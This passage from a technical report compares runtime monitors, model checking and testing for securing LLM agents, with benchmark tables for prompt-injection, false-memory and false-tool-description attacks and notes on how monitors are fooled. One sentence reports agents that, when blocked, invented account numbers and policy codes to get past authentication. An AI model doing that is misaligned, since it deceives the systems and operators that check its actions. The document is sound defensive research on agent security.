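The proofs about Agenra cover the functions that actually run, which is unusual. They still rely on the Python code that translates the policy and calls the tools, and they assume that calls happen one at a time.

### Attacks, completed tasks and delays

FAVA's main tests scored its decisions on 801 cases. It blocked 98.9% of the harmful actions and allowed 57.7% of the legitimate ones, but the totals hide a large difference between the test sets:

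| Test set | Harmful actions blocked | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAgentSafety | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 |
| OctoBench | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 |
| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 |
| ActPlane, recorded traces | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 |

On OpenAgentSafety and OctoBench, FAVA had to work out the rules from ordinary language, and it allowed only three of 72 legitimate actions. A guard that blocked everything would match FAVA's accuracy on OpenAgentSafety (84.4%) and slightly exceed it on OctoBench (92.6% against 90.8%). FAVA's perfect score on the recorded traces is also weak evidence, because the benchmark supplied the labels that FAVA would otherwise have had to find.

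Zhang and colleagues trace the errors to how the language model interpreted the task, not to the solver. In one case, FAVA blocked an apology because it quoted an insult the user had supplied.

Li and colleagues ran ToolFence with live agents on four benchmarks. These are the results for the language model Qwen3-max:

| Kind of attack | Attacks that succeed: no defense | Attacks that succeed: ToolFence | Tasks completed under attack: no defense | Tasks completed under attack: ToolFence |
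|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in data (AgentDojo) | 21.2% | 0% | 55.2% | 62.1% |
| Hidden instructions and false memories (ASB) | 40.2% | 4.2% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
| False tool descriptions (MCPTox) | 38.1% | 6.1% | 43.4% | 56.2% |
| Attacks spread over many steps (AgentLAB) | 76.3% | 29.4% | 35.1% | 50.3% |

Without any attack, ToolFence lowered task completion on AgentDojo from 66.3% to 64.3%. This is much better evidence of a usable monitor than FAVA's results, although the attacks on AgentLAB still succeeded in almost 30% of cases. In those attacks, false records made a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task, and the language model that reviews new permissions sometimes approved too much. In a separate test, the permission rules let through five harmful requests, all from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

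On ASB with Llama 3.3, removing ToolFence's argument checks raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the option to grant new permissions lowered completion under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, which is below the rate with no defense.

With Agenra, neither Qwen nor Hermes made an unauthorized send in 20 attacked runs. A hand-written guard did just as well. Qwen completed five of the 20 tasks and Hermes ten, with or without a guard, so blocking the send didn't help them complete more tasks. These trials used an earlier policy that didn't check where the text came from. In further trials with Claude models, none of the GitHub attacks succeeded even without a guard, so those trials can't show a benefit from having one.

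The delays depend mainly on how often a language model takes part:

| Monitor | When it uses a language model | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|
| FAVA | Before the task | 18.9 seconds on average to set up, then a median of 0.8 milliseconds per check |
| ToolFence | Before the task, and for some missing permissions | 10.3 seconds per task instead of 6.3 |
| Agenra | Never | 22 milliseconds to register a task; 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds for a workflow of three to five calls, including the tools |

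ToolFence's 1.63-fold slowdown is much smaller than the 12.95-fold slowdown that Li and colleagues measured for CaMeL, an earlier defense that also stopped every AgentDojo attack. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different tasks and computers.

The delays also don't show whether a system prevents races. ToolFence performs its check and reservation as one indivisible step, and Agenra uses a lock to keep calls from overlapping. FAVA's prototype doesn't handle concurrent calls or changes that occur between the check and the action, so it needs further work before it can protect a shared quota.

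### Relying on one method

Checking a design does not remove the need for a runtime monitor, although a complete search covers orders of events that nobody thought of and anything an attacker can make the agent request, and it adds no delay. Schneider notes that a program needs no monitor if someone has proved that it obeys the policy, but TLC checks only a model of the program. Five of the OpenClaw flaws described earlier were on paths that its models covered. The checked refund design also requires a monitor, because most of the repairs made in response to counterexamples put a check at the payment service.

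Testing alone is more attractive now that tests can control the schedule. The tests run the real code, so there is no separate model to keep in step with it, and Helwer expects much of the field to move in this direction. For a small existing service with a good simulator, this may be a better use of a week than writing a model. But the team still has to state what must never happen, which is the same invariant it would give to a checker. Testing also finds design faults only after somebody has written the code. Random runs cannot prove that a fault is absent, whereas TLC can search all 12 states of the repaired refund design in a moment, and the cutoff argument extends the result to any number of calls.

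The case for monitoring alone is strongest for agents, because they choose their steps as they go. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that static checks need an agent's workflow in advance, while a monitor can handle plans that nobody foresaw. A monitor also blocks a bad step whenever it comes up, however rare the order of events that leads to it. However, a monitor enforces its rules even if they are wrong. For example, OpenClaw's cap on pending requests worked as written but still let one account block another.

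Blocking an action also leaves the task unfinished. In the transaction-agent experiment mentioned earlier, agents responded to blocked actions by inventing account numbers and policy codes to get past authentication. To stop this, a monitor would have to check such identifiers against real records.

### Using the methods together

A monitor's rules are a small design, so an engineer can check them before use, as AWS Greenlight does. Schneider describes such rules as a type of automaton that model checkers already accept.

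Shivakumar and colleagues give an example of a harmless-looking change that breaks a monitor's rules. An agent may delete file B once under its first permission and file A once under its second, and each request uses up the first permission that fits. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, an agent that deletes A first uses up that permission. It can then delete A a second time but can no longer delete B. Every request that the old rules allowed is still allowed at the start, so comparing individual requests does not reveal the problem.

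Agenra's check tries to match every successful step under the old rules with a successful step under the new ones. The researchers wrote 51 rule changes to test it. The check approved all 21 that kept the old workflows intact and none of the 30 that didn't. These were constructed cases, so the result doesn't show how often the check would help with real changes.

A change can preserve old workflows and still be unsafe. For example, raising the quota for sending the report from one to two passes the check that old workflows still work, but it permits a second approved send. Agenra finds this with a separate search that runs the monitor's own checking functions on supplied tool results, much like a controlled simulation. With a limit of eight events, the search visited 12.3 million nodes in about two and a half minutes. With limits of four or five, it found no violation, but it also found no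 run in which the agent delivered the report, so a pass at those limits would have been vacuous.

The monitor can in turn enforce assumptions that the model relies on. The refund model assumes that only the host's calls can reach the payment service, and a gateway that holds the only valid credential ensures this. The proofs for Agenra assume one call at a time, which its lock enforces. TraceFix did not enforce the order of the agents' steps at runtime, so its checked protocols could still get stuck. If an approval must still be valid when the action takes effect, the monitor has to be part of the commit-time check at the sink.

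Tests can show whether the model and the code agree, which checking the model alone cannot. Shivakumar and colleagues modeled a real change in Dyad, an open-source app builder, that raised the quota of free messages from five to ten. They then ran Dyad's own quota functions with a simulated clock and database. The limits matched for successful messages, but the model omitted two of Dyad's behaviors: returning the quota when a message fails and resetting it after a time.

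The table below matches defects from the earlier sections with the method most likely to find each one. Where the table lists a monitor, the monitor limits the damage at run time.

| Defect | Best method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A token for managing domains can delete a database | Test of the token's real permissions | A model may contain only the intended permissions |
| Two refund rules differ at exactly $50 | Solver | It covers every amount |
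| A late call causes a double refund | Model checking | The fault is in the design and needs an unusual order |
| Two requests take the last place | Model checking for the design, controlled simulation for the code | The order is too rare for ordinary tests |
| A second handoff widens an agent's permissions | Model checking with three agents | No single request shows the fault |
| Two incomplete approvals pass as one | Model checking with two approvals | It needs a particular sequence of edits and revocations |
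| A lost call uses up the quota forever | Model checking of liveness | A monitor that only halts can't make progress happen |
| A cap covers a whole channel instead of one account | Test with two accounts | The invariant on the cap still holds |
| The program checks one form of a command and runs another | Test of the real code | The model has only one command |
| The payment service accepts calls that the model refuses | Comparison of logs with the model | The checker never returns a step that the model lacks |
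| A provider reports only part of each cost | Monitor that compares records with the bill | The host's own records add up |
| Hidden instructions redirect a payment | Tests for how often it happens, a monitor to block it | The frequency depends on the language model |
| A fraudster obtains 300 refunds of $49 | None; a monitor with a daily limit caps the loss | Each refund obeys the rules |
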